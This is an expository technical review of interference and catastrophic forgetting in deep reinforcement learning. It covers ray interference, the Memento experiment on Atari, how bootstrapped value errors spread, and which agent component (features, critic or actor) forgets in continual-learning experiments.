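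Training an agent on its own behaviour can keep its policy close to where it started, so this training does not always increase forgetting. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) found that language and robot models forgot less after on-policy reinforcement learning than after supervised training on the same new task.

### How one skill can stall another

Because an agent's data depends on its skill, learning can also slow even when the agent meets every part of a problem equally often. *Ray Interference* (Schaul, Borsa and colleagues, 2019) shows this with two situations and two actions. The first action earns a reward of 1 in situation 1, the second earns 1 in situation 2, and any other choice earns 0. Each situation has its own weight, but a third, shared weight raises the probability of the first action in both. The gradients of J₁ and J₂, the probabilities of choosing the right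 action in situations 1 and 2, have a cosine similarity of −0.5 everywhere, so a step that improves one skill tends to harm the other.

The agent learns by increasing the probability of actions that earned a reward. If it chooses correctly only 1% of the time, only 1% of its attempts teach it anything. Writing u = J(1 − J) for each skill, and taking very small steps, the speeds of learning are

speed of J₁ = u₁(2u₁ − u₂)

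speed of J₂ = u₂(2u₂ − u₁)

The first skill gets worse whenever u₂ is more than twice u₁. For example, when J₁ = 0.05 and J₂ = 0.20, J₁ changes at a rate of about −0.003 and J₂ at about +0.044, so the better skill improves at the expense of the weaker one. Schaul and colleagues call regions where this happens "winner-take-all". About 59% of starting points near zero skill lie in such a region, if all directions from zero are equally likely.

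Once the second skill is complete, u₂ is close to zero and no longer holds back the first. But if J₁ has fallen to 0.01 by then, the first skill's learning speed is only 0.0002, compared with 0.125 when J₁ is 0.5. Learning stays slow until the agent has chosen the right action often enough to speed up. At J₁ = 0.01, supervised training, which supplies the correct answer every time, would be 100 times faster. Half of the agents that started with J₁ + J₂ = 0.2 hit a plateau flat enough to make learning about ten times slower than necessary.

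These plateaus need both negative interference between the parts and a link between current skill and the amount of useful data. When Schaul and colleagues gave each situation its own weights, the winner-take-all regions disappeared and severe plateaus became rare. Supervised training and data from uniformly random actions removed the plateaus even though the weights were still shared. Deeper or wider networks did not change the pattern. With eight situations and eight actions, agents typically learned a few skills together and then the rest one at a time, and each plateau lasted far longer than the one before.

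In the two-situation problem, the experimenter presents both situations equally often. In most reinforcement learning, the agent's skill also affects which situations it meets, so the link can be stronger. Schaul and colleagues suspect that this causes plateaus in Atari games, for instance when a Ms. Pac-Man agent has to learn both to collect pellets and to avoid ghosts. They did not test this, and they note that some agents trained on many tasks at once show no visible plateaus.

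## Can an agent interfere with itself within a single task?

An agent meets many different situations in one Atari game, and training on a late one can damage its play in an early one. Researchers still usually count the game as one task because its rules and rewards stay the same. Schaul and colleagues suspected that this interference causes learning to plateau in some games. Fedus, Ghosh and colleagues (2020) tested the idea across the standard suite of Atari games in *On Catastrophic Interference in Atari 2600 Games*.

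### The Memento experiment

Fedus and colleagues first trained Rainbow, an improved version of DQN, on Montezuma's Revenge with an extra reward for exploring. Its score climbed quickly to about 6,600 points and stayed there however long it trained. In what they called the Memento experiment, they then copied the stalled agent and started each of the copy's episodes where the original had stalled. The copy had its own weights, so training on the later rooms could no longer harm the original's play in the earlier ones. The copy reliably got past the plateau and reached scores of up to 14,500.

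To repeat this for every game, they needed an automatic way to find the starting point. They took a recorded game from the agent's replay buffer and chose the first moment at which its score reached its highest value. These are the median gains over the original agent:

| Agent | Median gain |
|---|---|
| Rainbow copy, one starting point | 25.0% |
| Rainbow copy, several starting points | 11.9% |
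| Rainbow, twice the training | 3.3% |
| Rainbow, twice the network capacity | 7.4% |
| DQN copy, one starting point | 17% |

The Rainbow copy improved on the original in 75% of the games, including Breakout and Asterix, which have no sequence of rooms to work through. Within 5 million frames, it matched the median gain that the original made in 200 million extra frames.

The two controls test whether the gain could come from the copy's additional training or from the doubled number of weights. Additional training alone achieved little, and so did a single network with as many weights as the original and the copy together. (The larger network's gain is listed as 7.4% in the main text and as zero in an appendix caption, both far below 25%.) The larger network still shares its weights across the whole game, so the comparison suggests that separating the weights matters more than adding more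 of them.

Loss of plasticity is a poor explanation too. If the stalled network had become unable to learn, a copy of it should have stalled as well. With Rainbow, copies that kept the old weights did slightly better than ones that started from random weights, and with DQN they did slightly worse.

The controls do not separate interference from the benefit of a better starting point. The copy spends all its training time beyond the plateau, whereas the original must play through the early rooms in every episode and may seldom get that far. Fedus and colleagues argue that exploration did not hold the original back, because its replay buffer already contained experience from beyond the plateau. But that experience may have been too scarce or too uniform. They also compare their result with Go-Explore, which returns an agent to the edge of what it has explored and lets it continue from there,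 but this could help even an agent that never forgets. A stricter test would let a single network start some of its episodes at the plateau, so that it saw the same states as the original and the copy combined. If it still stalled, sharing weights would be the likely cause.

A small experiment in *Measuring and Mitigating Interference in Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) comes closer to this test. It places an agent in an environment with two unconnected rooms, where the best route in one runs in the opposite direction to the best route in the other. The agent always knows its position and which room it is in, so there is no reward conflict. A third of the way through training, the experiment moves the agent from the first room to the second. A DQN agent's performance in the first room collapsed, while an agent with a separate, fixed set of features for each room kept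 its performance there. Both agents saw the rooms in the same order, so the order caused a collapse only when the rooms shared features. However, the forced move makes this experiment closer to a sequence of two tasks than an Atari game is.

### Errors in one part of a game

Fedus and colleagues also measured interference more directly. They divided each game into segments by score, grouping all moments with the same score. In Montezuma's Revenge, for example, collecting the first key changes the score and so starts a new segment. They trained the network on one segment at a time and recorded how its prediction error changed in all the others. This error, called the temporal-difference (TD) error, is the gap between a value estimate and its bootstrapped target.

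In Pong, training on any one segment generally reduced the errors in all of them. In Montezuma's Revenge, training on any one of the first five segments reduced the errors in that segment and raised them in the other four. Q*bert mostly resembled Pong, except that training on later segments made predictions worse for the start of the game. Breakout resembled Montezuma's Revenge, but training on late segments harmed predictions for early ones more than the reverse.

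The results match the Memento experiment, in which the copies made no significant progress in Pong and Q*bert but did in Montezuma's Revenge and Breakout. The comparison covers only four games, which the researchers chose because they already knew how the copies had performed in them. A larger prediction error also doesn't necessarily change the agent's behaviour, because the best action may still have the highest estimated value.

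In Montezuma's Revenge, the replay buffer mixed old and new experience for only part of training, which limited its protection against this damage. Early batches came almost entirely from the first segment, because the agent had not yet discovered the others. Later batches mixed all the segments, then came mostly from the last one, and after that the agent swung between segments. Fedus and colleagues attribute this partly to Rainbow's sampling method, which favours experiences with large errors. They point out that even uniform sampling can shift in this way, because an agent that struggles at the edge of its ability produces a lot of data there.

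### The same data in a different order

The order of an agent's data can make it forget even without a critic or separate stages. In *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training*, Shen, Milani and colleagues (2026) studied language models trained to solve puzzles, mathematics problems and programming exercises. Training draws problems at random, and the model writes several answers to each. It learns to favour answers that score above the group's average, so it learns nothing from a problem when its answers are all right or all wrong. The useful data therefore changes as the model improves, even though the set of problems is fixed.

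To isolate this effect, Shen and colleagues saved the above-average answers from a reinforcement-learning run. They then trained two fresh copies of the original model on them by supervised learning, one in the order in which the answers had appeared and the other in random order. For each test problem they compared the model's final success rate with the best it had reached during training. The average drop, in percentage points, was larger for the original order in all six combinations of model and subject, including these three:

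| Model and subject | Original order | Random order |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, logic puzzles | 9.5 | 7.2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, mathematics | 7.9 | 3.6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, programming | 12.4 | 4.3 |

Both copies saw the same answers, each once, so the difference came from the order. Forgetting did not always lead to a worse final result. The copies trained in the original order also reached higher peaks, and in two of the six combinations they finished ahead.

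Shen and colleagues also followed a model during reinforcement learning itself, on arithmetic puzzles in which letters stand for digits. The model stopped producing correct answers to puzzles it had once solved. Soon it could learn from almost none of the training puzzles, and its success rate stalled at 31.8%.

### How one wrong value spreads

Bootstrapping creates a further problem for agents that learn values. In Q-learning, the target for taking action a in state s is

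y = r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

where the maximum is over the actions a′ available in the next state s′. In supervised learning, damage to the prediction for one example leaves the correct answers for all the others as they were. Here, damage to the estimate for s′ also changes the target for s.

Suppose an agent always moves from s₁ to s₂ to s₃ and receives a reward of 1 when it leaves s₃. It has one action in each state, and γ = 0.9. The network's estimates are correct until an update for some unrelated situation raises the estimate for s₃ to 1.5. To show the effect of the targets alone, assume that each later update changes only one state's estimate and moves it all the way to its target:

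| Event | s₁ | s₂ | s₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct estimates | 0.81 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Unrelated update raises s₃ | 0.81 | 0.90 | 1.50 |
| Agent updates s₂ | 0.81 | 1.35 | 1.50 |
| Agent updates s₁ | 1.215 | 1.35 | 1.50 |
| Agent updates s₃ | 1.215 | 1.35 | 1.00 |

By the time the real reward has corrected s₃, the error has spread to the other two states, and each needs another update to recover. If the agent stops visiting s₃, nothing corrects the original mistake, and the wrong targets persist.

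With several actions, taking the maximum also favours overestimates. If two actions in s′ are both worth 1, and interference raises one estimate to 1.3 and lowers the other to 0.7, the average error is zero, but the target uses 1.3.

### Targets that move with the network

In a real network, the estimate and its target also depend on the same weights, so updating the estimate can move the target. A standard example has two states and one shared weight w. The estimate is w for the first state and 2w for the second. No state gives any reward, so the correct weight is 0. With w = 1 and γ = 0.9, the first state's estimate is 1 and its target is 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. A step of size 0.1 on the first state moves w to 1.08, which raises the target to 1.944. The gap has grown from 0.8 to 0.864, and each further step on the first state increases w by another 8%.

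Training on the second state as well would stop this. The episode ends there, so its target is 0, and one joint step on both states reduces w from 1 to 0.68. The estimates diverge only if the agent bootstraps, shares weights between states, and learns from data that leaves out the states its targets depend on. Textbooks call this combination the "deadly triad"; *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists its parts as function approximation, bootstrapping and off-policy learning.

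DQN and similar agents slow the process with a target network, an older copy of the weights that computes the targets and is updated only occasionally. If the copy keeps w at 1, the target stays at 1.8 and the estimate settles there. When the agent refreshes the copy, the target jumps to 3.24, so in this example the growth continues in steps. *Target-Aligned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that old copies can steer an update towards out-of-date values. In *Towards a practical measure of interference for reinforcement learning* (Liu, White and colleagues, 2020), the target network's refresh rate was a dominant influence on how much updates damaged the agent's policy.

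Fedus and colleagues kept the target network fixed while they measured errors by segment, so the harm they found in Montezuma's Revenge came from ordinary fitting to fixed targets. Each refresh of the target network would then pass some of that harm into the new targets.

Generalisation between neighbouring states can feed the same loop. Suppose a reward raises Q(s, a), and the next state s′ looks much like s. The network will probably raise Q(s′, a) too, and the target for Q(s, a) can then include this higher estimate, because it takes the maximum over actions in s′. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) found that this maximum unusually often selected the action the agent had just taken. In the extreme case, where the network gives both states the same value q, the updates follow q ← r + γq and settle at r/(1 − γ).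 With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 would then produce an estimate of 10, even if the agent could collect it only once.

These side effects are common during training. *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect* reports that in earlier work on Double DQN, a variant of DQN, one ordinary update changed the highest-valued action in about 10% of the states in the buffer. Changed estimates alter the agent's actions and training targets, which then bias the next update.

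### Do neighbouring states help each other?

Bootstrapping also seems to affect how much a network generalises. In *Interference and Generalization in Temporal Difference Learning*, Bengio, Pineau and Precup (2020) use "interference" for the dot product of two gradients, whether positive (helpful) or negative (harmful). "Alignment" is a clearer name.

Bengio and colleagues compared image classifiers with agents that had to classify the same images by exploring them. An agent began with a small window at the centre of an image and could move the window or guess the class. The episode ended when it guessed correctly or after 20 steps. Among the classifiers, low alignment went with good generalisation, and the correlation between alignment and the gap between training and test performance was above 0.9. Among agents that learned values, the relationship reversed once they had enough training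 images, and those with low alignment tended to have memorised the images. The trend was much weaker when the results for all sizes of training set were pooled.

They saw a similar difference in three Atari games. They trained networks on games recorded from an expert agent, updated each network on one moment of a game, and measured how its errors changed at moments up to 30 steps earlier or later. When the network copied the expert's values by ordinary regression, an update tended to reduce the errors for about ten steps on either side. Under Q-learning, the benefit was less than a tenth as large and faded faster with distance. With some optimisers it became slightly negative.

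Bengio and colleagues used TD(λ), a method that replaces part of the bootstrapped target with rewards the agent actually received. The closer λ is to 1, the less the target depends on the network's own estimates. In Ms. Pac-Man, raising λ toward 1 made the gradients for moments close together in time more similar.

Their explanation is that bootstrapped errors can change sign from one state to the next. The effect of an update at x on the error at y depends on the product

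δₓ × δᵧ × K(x, y)

where δ is the TD error and K is the kernel, the influence of one state's update on another's output. Neighbouring states usually look alike, so K is positive, and the update helps if both errors have the same sign. Take a row of states with estimates 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, no rewards and γ = 1. Each target is 1 above its estimate, so raising any estimate also moves its neighbours in the right direction. If the estimates are 1, 2, 1, 2, 1, 2 instead, the errors are the same size but alternate in sign, and raising one estimate pushes half of the others the wrong way. In Ms. Pac-Man, DQN networks with high values of K and frequent changes of sign scored much worse than the rest.

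*Learning Dynamics and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) similarly found that when agents were trained with TD methods, an update in one state had little effect on other states, much as in a lookup table. With policy gradients, which adjust the policy directly, an update in one state had a large effect on the policy in other states.

Low alignment does not necessarily contradict the harmful interference that Fedus and colleagues found, even though a lookup table would not interfere at all, because the two studies measured different things. Bengio and colleagues measured the average effect of a single update on nearby moments, while Fedus and colleagues trained on a whole segment and looked at distant parts of the game. Small harmful effects can add up over many updates, and an average near zero can result from large helpful and harmful effects that cancel out.

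The harm may also contribute to the low alignment. Bengio and colleagues' analysis suggests that alignment between similar states tends to fall when their errors have opposite signs. A network could therefore generalise weakly partly because earlier generalisation kept pushing values the wrong way. Bengio and colleagues hypothesise this, but their correlations do not prove it. If it is right, an agent can learn little about one situation from neighbouring ones while still damaging what it knows about others.

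### Larger critics, normalisation and new losses

Later work suggests that network size matters more than the Memento controls implied. In *Compute-Optimal Scaling for Value-Based Deep RL*, Fu, Rybkin and colleagues (2025) trained critics between 256 and 4,096 units wide, using modern designs with regularisation and skip connections. For small critics, larger batches reduced the TD error on training data but often raised it on held-out transitions. Larger critics could use larger batches without this problem.

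Fu and colleagues suggest that a small critic uses the same features for too many situations, so fitting some targets worsens the estimates for others, and these estimates then become the next targets. To test whether the targets caused the problem, they trained a second, "passive" critic to match the main critic's targets without influencing them. When the main critic was small, even a large passive critic had high held-out errors. When the main critic was large, smaller passive critics matched its targets fairly well. The test supports their claim that poor targets cause much of the problem, but it doesn't show directly that shared features made the targets poor.

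Larger networks do not always perform better. *Module-Specific Training Strategies for Effective Network Scaling in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that critics with at least 33 million weights often collapsed without connections that skip layers. At ordinary sizes, the most useful change was layer normalisation, which rescales the activity of each layer. In *Simplifying Deep Temporal Difference Learning*, Gallici, Fellows and colleagues (2024) proved that this kind of regularisation can make TD learning converge without a target network or replay buffer, even on off-policy data.

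However, stable values do not always bring better behaviour. *Rank Collapse Is Recoverable, Growing |Q| Is Not* (2026) compared critics with and without layer normalisation over 32 pairs of runs on a simulated walking task, with many updates per sample. A warning system for runaway values flagged 17 of the critics without normalisation and none of those with it. But in the pairs where it flagged neither critic, the agent with the normalised critic ended with about a third of the return of the agent with the ordinary critic.

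Another approach changes the loss so that the critic learns by classification, predicting probabilities over a range of possible values instead of a single number. Farebrother, Orbay and colleagues (2024), in *Stop Regressing*, found that this made value learning more robust to noisy and moving targets, with gains of about 30% on single Atari games when they enlarged a particular type of network. Yet the Rainbow agent in the Memento experiment already learned distributions of returns in a similar way, and its copy gained more than DQN's did (25% against 17%), so the loss alone evidently did not remove the interference.

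Nauman, Cygan and colleagues (2025) combined all three changes in *Bigger, Regularized, Categorical* and scaled critics to a billion weights. Gradients conflicted less often as the critics grew. The agents learned many tasks at once, so this result may not hold for different parts of one game. Repeating the Memento experiment with such a critic would test whether it does. If a larger, normalised network prevents the interference, a separate copy that starts at the plateau should gain little.

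## Which part of the agent forgets: the features, the critic or the policy?

An actor-critic agent can lose a skill in several ways. The trunk may stop computing the features needed for hammering, the head may no longer fit features that are still there, or a faulty critic may train the actor out of a movement it could already perform. Experiments that separate these cases suggest that which part fails depends largely on how much old data the agent keeps. Later training overwrites the features if the agent keeps no old data, but if it keeps all of it, the features can stay usable while the policy still gets worse. The critic also loses its old estimates, but this does harm only while an actor is still learning from them.

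### The last layer or the hidden layers?

In 2020, Liu and colleagues measured how much damage each part of a Q-network does when it learns. Their agent balanced a pole on a cart, using a network with two hidden layers. For every batch of data, they updated the hidden layers first and the last layer second. After each update, they ran simulated episodes to estimate how much return the agent's policy had lost. Most updates do little harm, so they averaged the worst tenth. These are the losses over ten runs:

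| Agent | Updates to hidden layers | Updates to last layer |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 5.05 | 18.23 |
| Smaller steps in the last layer | 3.83 | 14.05 |
| Network trained to have sparse features | 3.48 | 5.09 |

The agents' overall performance was between 84 and 90, so a bad update to the last layer of the ordinary network lowered it by about a fifth. A bad update to the hidden layers lowered it by about 6%.

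The third row shows that the hidden layers also affect interference. They produce the feature vectors, and a last-layer update spreads further when those vectors overlap more. The sparse network's last layer learned by the same rule as before, but its interference fell by 72%. So most of the interference came from updates to the last layer, but the features determined how far those updates spread.

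The experiment covers one simple task and one shared head that every update changes, whereas in Continual World the old heads never change. It also measures the harm from single updates, but small changes to the hidden layers could add up over a million steps of training on another task.

Ramasesh, Dyer and Raghu (2020), in *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting*, studied where forgetting occurs in image classifiers. They split CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, into two tasks of five classes each and gave each task its own head. They then used centred kernel alignment to compare each layer's response to the same images before and after training on the second task. The layers near the input hardly changed, while those near the output changed a lot. Freezing the lowest layers during the second task had little effect on how well the network learned it.

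They also reset some layers to their weights from the end of the first task. Resetting the highest hidden layers raised accuracy on the first task significantly, and resetting the lowest ones helped much less. They did not reset the output heads, so the forgetting came from hidden layers close to the output. The pattern held in three types of network.

Ramasesh and colleagues also proved that, in a simplified network whose features stay fixed after the first task, forgetting occurs only if the two tasks' features overlap.

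Both studies support a narrower version of the claim that shared features cause interference. In the image classifiers, sharing the lowest layers did almost no harm, and most of the harm came from layers whose features had become specific to a task. In the Q-network, a shared last layer did more immediate harm than the hidden layers, though this harm depended on the features overlapping.

### Lost features or an outdated head?

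Features can change and still contain information about an old task. In *Catastrophic Forgetting as Accessibility Collapse*, Trivedi and Melwani (2026) trained an image classifier on ten groups of ten classes in turn, and its accuracy on the first group fell from 0.548 to 0.000. They then froze the network and trained only a new output layer on images from the first group. Accuracy recovered to 0.415, about three quarters of the original. They also trained simple linear classifiers, called probes, on the features from each of the network's four blocks of layers. On the old task, probes on the first three blocks scored as well as before or slightly better, while probes on the last block scored 76% of their former result.

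Some of that recovery may have come from training the new probes rather than from the network's old training. Before any forgetting, a probe on the first block reached an accuracy of 0.645, higher than the network's own 0.548. To measure how much old knowledge survived, Trivedi and Melwani would also have needed to probe a network that had never learned the first group.

*Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) found a similar gap in a controlled model of features and the outputs computed from them. When two tasks partly overlapped, accuracy on the old task fell by 0.26, but a newly trained probe's accuracy fell by only 0.12. In some cases the features had grown larger, so the old output layer responded too strongly, as A's head did in the two-weight network.

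How much of the old information survives also depends on how long the new training lasts. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, trained small language models on an artificial grammar with several equivalent forms for each symbol, then continued training them on text that used only half of these forms. The models soon stopped writing the dropped forms but could still interpret them in the input. The features that supported this interpretation began to deteriorate only after orders of magnitude more training.

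Halving the learning rate doubled the time until the models stopped writing the dropped forms, but quadrupled the time until their features deteriorated. Luo and colleagues attribute the slower deterioration to random noise in the weight updates, which accumulates after the behaviour has changed. They saw a similar delay in a model that learned two languages and then trained on only one. In both cases, however, the second stage of training used a subset of what the model already knew. A robot arm that has to learn pushing after hammering needs to change its trunk much more, so its features may not last as long.

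### The world model remembers, but the policy gets worse

Nijjer's agent, which learned four grid tasks in turn, lets us test whole components separately. It is a version of DreamerV3, which learns a world model and trains its actor entirely on sequences that the model generates. Each sequence starts from a stored experience and lasts 15 steps. The world model has 17 million weights and includes an encoder that turns images into an internal state, and heads that predict rewards and whether the episode will continue. The actor is a separate network of 1.8 million weights.

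The tasks come from MiniGrid, a set of small puzzles in which the agent sees only part of its surroundings. It has to open a locked door, pass through a gap in a wall, pass through a gap in a strip of lava, and find its way through two rooms. The buffer keeps all the old data, so the world model continues to train on every task. Nijjer ran the sequence with three random seeds and tested the agent every 2,000 steps on ten episodes of each task it had learned.

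At the end, the agent still scored about 0.96 on the door, 0.94 on the lava and 0.79 to 0.82 on the two rooms. In all three runs, the only one of its four skills it lost was the wall, where it scored 0.35, 0.51 and 0.25, below the pass mark of 0.6.

Nijjer tested whether the world model had forgotten the wall task by comparing the rewards it predicted at successful steps with those it predicted at steps without a reward. The gap was 0.99, 1.06 and 1.01 times its size at the end of training on the wall task. The model also predicted rewards correctly on recent episodes in which the declining policy had failed. Its predictions of when an episode would end scored between 0.95 and 1.0 at every checkpoint.

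The critic's average estimate for old states rose from 0.84 to 0.91, which Nijjer takes as a sign that it remembered their value. This evidence is weaker because a critic should estimate the return of the current policy, so its estimates should fall if that policy now fails more often from those states. The rise could reflect either good memory or a critic that had become too optimistic, and the average estimate is not enough to tell which.

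Nijjer concludes that under full replay the actor forgets while the world model keeps what the old tasks need. Shared layers could still cause the forgetting, because all four tasks use the actor's hidden layers. The experiment points to the actor rather than the encoder, but it does not show which of the actor's layers changed the behaviour.

### What freezing does

Nijjer froze the actor after it had learned a task, which protected it from later updates, but kept training the world model. The old task's scores still fell to 0.0, 0.0 and 0.07, because the features the actor received had changed. This test seems to have run without replay, since Nijjer later cites it as the no-replay case, in which new training completely overwrites the old features. An unprotected agent without replay did little better, with its score on the first of two tasks falling from 0.96 to 0.0, 0.27 and 0.12.

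Frozen actors did much better when the world model kept training on old data. Nijjer stored a copy of the actor for each of the four tasks, and all five runs passed every task when the agent used the right copy. The copy for the wall task averaged 0.62, compared with 0.37 for the actor that kept learning. So with replay, the features stayed close enough to their old form for an old actor to use them, though not perfectly. When a classifier chose the copy from the agent's observations, only three of the five runs passed, mainly because the wall score was close to the pass mark.

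Freezing the world model instead stopped the agent from learning the new task. The actor learns only from imagined experience, which the frozen model could generate only for the old task. Nijjer ended this test early, after a single run.

Replay has a similarly uneven effect in supervised learning. *Heads collapse, features stay* (2025) reports that a small replay buffer was enough to keep old classes distinguishable in a network's features, but the output layer needed a much larger one. This gap between the features and the output layer was much smaller when each task had its own head, and disappeared only when the network replayed nearly all the old data. Nijjer's buffer held all the old data and the actor still forgot the wall task, so a shortage of stored data cannot explain that forgetting.

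### Teaching the skill again without new experience

If the world model retains what it learned about the wall task, the actor should be able to relearn the skill from it. To test this, Nijjer froze the whole model at the end of the task sequence and retrained only the actor, starting its imagined sequences from stored wall episodes. The actor had up to 20,000 updates and no new interaction with the real task. Nijjer compared two ways of learning from the same model.

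The first method was DreamerV3's usual reinforcement learning, which failed in all three runs. One actor reached 0.84 and then fell back to 0.38, one never got above 0.57, and one dropped to zero and also lost most of its skill on another task. The second method had the current actor generate sequences, scored them with the model's reward and value predictions, and trained the actor to copy the best quarter. This restored the skill in all three runs, after 2,000, 3,500 and 7,500 updates. Scores rose from 0.38 to 0.85, from 0.66 to 0.92 and from 0.66 to 0.85, and the other tasks stayed intact.

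Both methods used the same frozen model and the same starting states, so the learning rule, rather than lost features or missing data, explains why only one worked. However, two of the actors started at 0.66, so they had not lost the skill entirely. The successful method also copies sequences that the damaged actor produces itself, and an actor that never succeeded would give it little to copy.

Nijjer does not know why reinforcement learning failed, and lists three untested explanations. The critic may be too optimistic about imagined states, which would lead the actor to pursue rewards it never receives. The updates may be so noisy that they disturb other skills through the actor's shared weights. Or the failure may be related to loss of plasticity.

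*ACCRUE*, a robot agent that learns assembly tasks, provides similar evidence. It uses a small actor and critic to adjust the movements proposed by a large pretrained robot model. Training the actor to copy the previous actor's outputs on a few stored episodes sharply reduced forgetting, but replaying the same number of episodes through the usual actor-critic objective raised the forgetting score from 0.409 to 0.516. The paper attributes this increase to the critic, whose estimates for old tasks become unreliable when it sees only a few old episodes.

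### Rehearsing in imagination

Nijjer adapted the successful retraining method to prevent forgetting. In the new method, called dream rehearsal, the actor makes 50 updates for each earlier task after every 2,000 steps on a new one. In each update, it imagines sequences from the earlier task's stored states and learns to copy the best quarter of them. The agent needs no task labels or extra weights, and with four tasks the rehearsal adds about 15% to the computation.

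With dream rehearsal, all three runs passed all four tasks, and the average score on the wall rose from 0.37 to 0.82. All three runs also passed every task in a longer sequence of eight. Copying the stored real episodes worked too, but the wall score averaged only 0.68 over three runs. The estimated difference between the two methods was 0.13, with a confidence interval from 0.07 to 0.24.

The method depends on scoring the imagined sequences correctly, and the first scoring rule relied too much on the critic. In the lava task, 99.7% of the imagined sequences ended before the 15th step because the agent either reached the goal or died, but the rule kept adding predicted rewards and a final value estimate after the end. As a result, the agent walked into lava in 10% to 38% of the sequences the actor copied.

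The corrected rule puts predicted success ahead of the critic's estimates. Let pₜ be the probability that the imagined episode is still running at step t, rₜ the predicted reward, V the critic's estimate and H the length of the sequence. Then

realised = Σ γᵗ pₜ rₜ

score = 10 × [1 if realised > 0.3, otherwise 0] + realised + γᴴ p_H V(s_H)

An imagined sequence that earns a reward gets a bonus of 10, so it ranks above any sequence with only a promising value estimate. The final value term adds little or nothing to sequences that end early, because p_H is then close to zero. With this rule, the agent passed the lava task in 95%, 100% and 67% of tests after learning it, up from 27%, 19% and 42%.

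Nijjer's experiments were small and used only one task order for each sequence length, and Nijjer notes that two runs with the same seed can give quite different results. The comparison between the two retraining methods is the clearest result, since all three runs of one method exceeded the threshold and none of the other's did. It is still unknown whether this holds for larger models and harder environments.

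### What each component passes on

Another approach is to ask which component helps most when an agent learns something new. Wołczyk, Pascanu and colleagues (2022), in *Disentangling Transfer in Continual Reinforcement Learning*, trained the Continual World arm on one task and then on a second, for all 100 ordered pairs of ten tasks. They carried some components over from the first task and started the others afresh. Besides the actor and critic, they tested whether to use the old policy to collect data during the first 10,000 steps, when SAC normally acts at random. The last two columns count the pairs where the effect was clearly positive or negative:

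| Carried over to the second task | Average forward transfer | Pairs helped | Pairs harmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actor | 0.06 | 30 | 5 |
| Old policy for early exploration | 0.09 | 28 | 9 |
| Critic | 0.20 | 54 | 5 |
| All three | 0.35 | 70 | 1 |
| Critic, with only its head allowed to train | −1.29 | 0 | 100 |

Carrying over the critic helped most, and the gains from carrying over each part separately added up to almost exactly the gain from carrying over all three. Giving the critic a new head for the second task worked better than keeping the old one (0.20 against 0.15), but the actor did better with its old head (0.12 against 0.06). A plausible reason is that two tasks can share movements but have different rewards, so old value estimates are a worse starting point than old actions.

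These numbers measure how useful a component is for the next task, not how much it forgets. A critic could be an excellent starting point for learning to push and still lose everything it had learned about hammering. The last row of the table shows that the critic has to be free to change.

A forward transfer of −1.29 means the arm learned almost nothing. If a fresh agent's average success during training is b, an agent that never succeeds has a forward transfer of −b/(1 − b), which is −1.29 when b is about 0.56. In computer vision, by contrast, researchers often freeze a network trained on one set of images and train only a new head for another. To find out why this fails here, Wołczyk and colleagues froze different parts of the critic's four hidden layers and let the rest learn:

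| Frozen layers of the critic | Average forward transfer |
|---|---|
| None | 0.20 |
| Third and fourth | 0.07 |
| Second to fourth | −0.28 |
| First and second | −0.36 |
| First to third | −0.82 |
| All four | −1.29 |

Freezing the two layers nearest the input did far more harm than freezing the two nearest the output. Letting only the first of the four layers learn raised forward transfer from −1.29 to −0.28. This is roughly the reverse of what Ramasesh and colleagues found in image classifiers, where freezing the lowest layers did little harm.

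The inputs may explain part of the difference. Early layers of an image network detect edges and textures, which occur in almost any photograph. The robot's observation is a list of twelve coordinates, and the same coordinate can give the position of a hammer in one task and of a faucet in another. The first layer may therefore have to combine the coordinates differently for each task. Wołczyk and colleagues suggest that the later layers hold more abstract skills, which remain useful once the early layers have adapted to the new task, but they did not test this directly.

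If the critic's frozen features cannot represent the new task's values, bootstrapping carries the resulting errors into later targets. A critic that cannot adapt also prevents the actor from learning.

### Should an agent protect its critic?

An agent that must remember old tasks could protect its actor, its critic or both. Wołczyk and colleagues tested this on the ten-task sequence. They first chose a good strength for the actor's protection and then added a similar penalty on changes to the critic. They did this for behavioural cloning, EWC and L2, which penalises any movement away from the old weights. These are the final success rates:

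| Strength of the critic's penalty | Cloning | EWC | L2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.82 | 0.66 | 0.53 |
| 0.001 | 0.77 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| 1 | 0.65 | 0.27 | 0.49 |
| 100 | 0.48 | 0.12 | 0.45 |

Penalty strengths aren't comparable across methods, so only the trend within each column matters. Very weak penalties made little difference, and strong ones reduced performance for every method. L2 performance held up at higher strengths than the others but fell to 0.13 at a strength of 100,000. In the task-pair experiments, cloning the actor left forward transfer almost unchanged, at 0.37 compared with 0.35 without cloning. Cloning the critic as well reduced it to −0.04.

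Wołczyk and colleagues suggest that bootstrapping makes the critic very sensitive to any bias a penalty introduces. For example, if the penalty holds every estimate 0.01 above its target, each state's estimate is too high by 0.01 plus γ times the error in the next state's estimate. Over a long sequence of states, the error grows to 0.01/(1 − γ), which is 1 when γ = 0.99. In ordinary regression with fixed targets, the same penalty would cause an error of only 0.01. A real penalty pushes some estimates up and others down, so part of the error would cancel.

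Protecting the critic also helps little in this benchmark, because only the actor moves the arm after training on a task ends. Outdated value estimates do harm only if they are used to train the actor on old tasks.

*ACCRUE* follows this reasoning. Its critic starts each task with the weights it had at the end of the previous one but learns only from the current task's data. Only the actor rehearses old tasks. The image encoder stays fixed, so the inherited networks always receive the same kind of features. To test these choices, the experimenters changed one at a time on a sequence of nut threading, peg insertion and gear meshing:

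| Version of the agent | Final success | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.961 | 0.037 |
| Encoder taken from the robot model, which changes between tasks | 0.883 | 0.113 |
| Critic reset for each task | 0.942 | 0.054 |
| Critic also trained on old episodes | 0.925 | 0.067 |

The changing encoder did the most damage, though, as noted, the two encoders also differ in other ways. The effects of the critic's settings are too small to interpret with confidence. In a separate test of buffer sizes on the same sequence, an agent with apparently identical settings reached 0.925 with a forgetting score of 0.062, almost the same as the worst critic variant.

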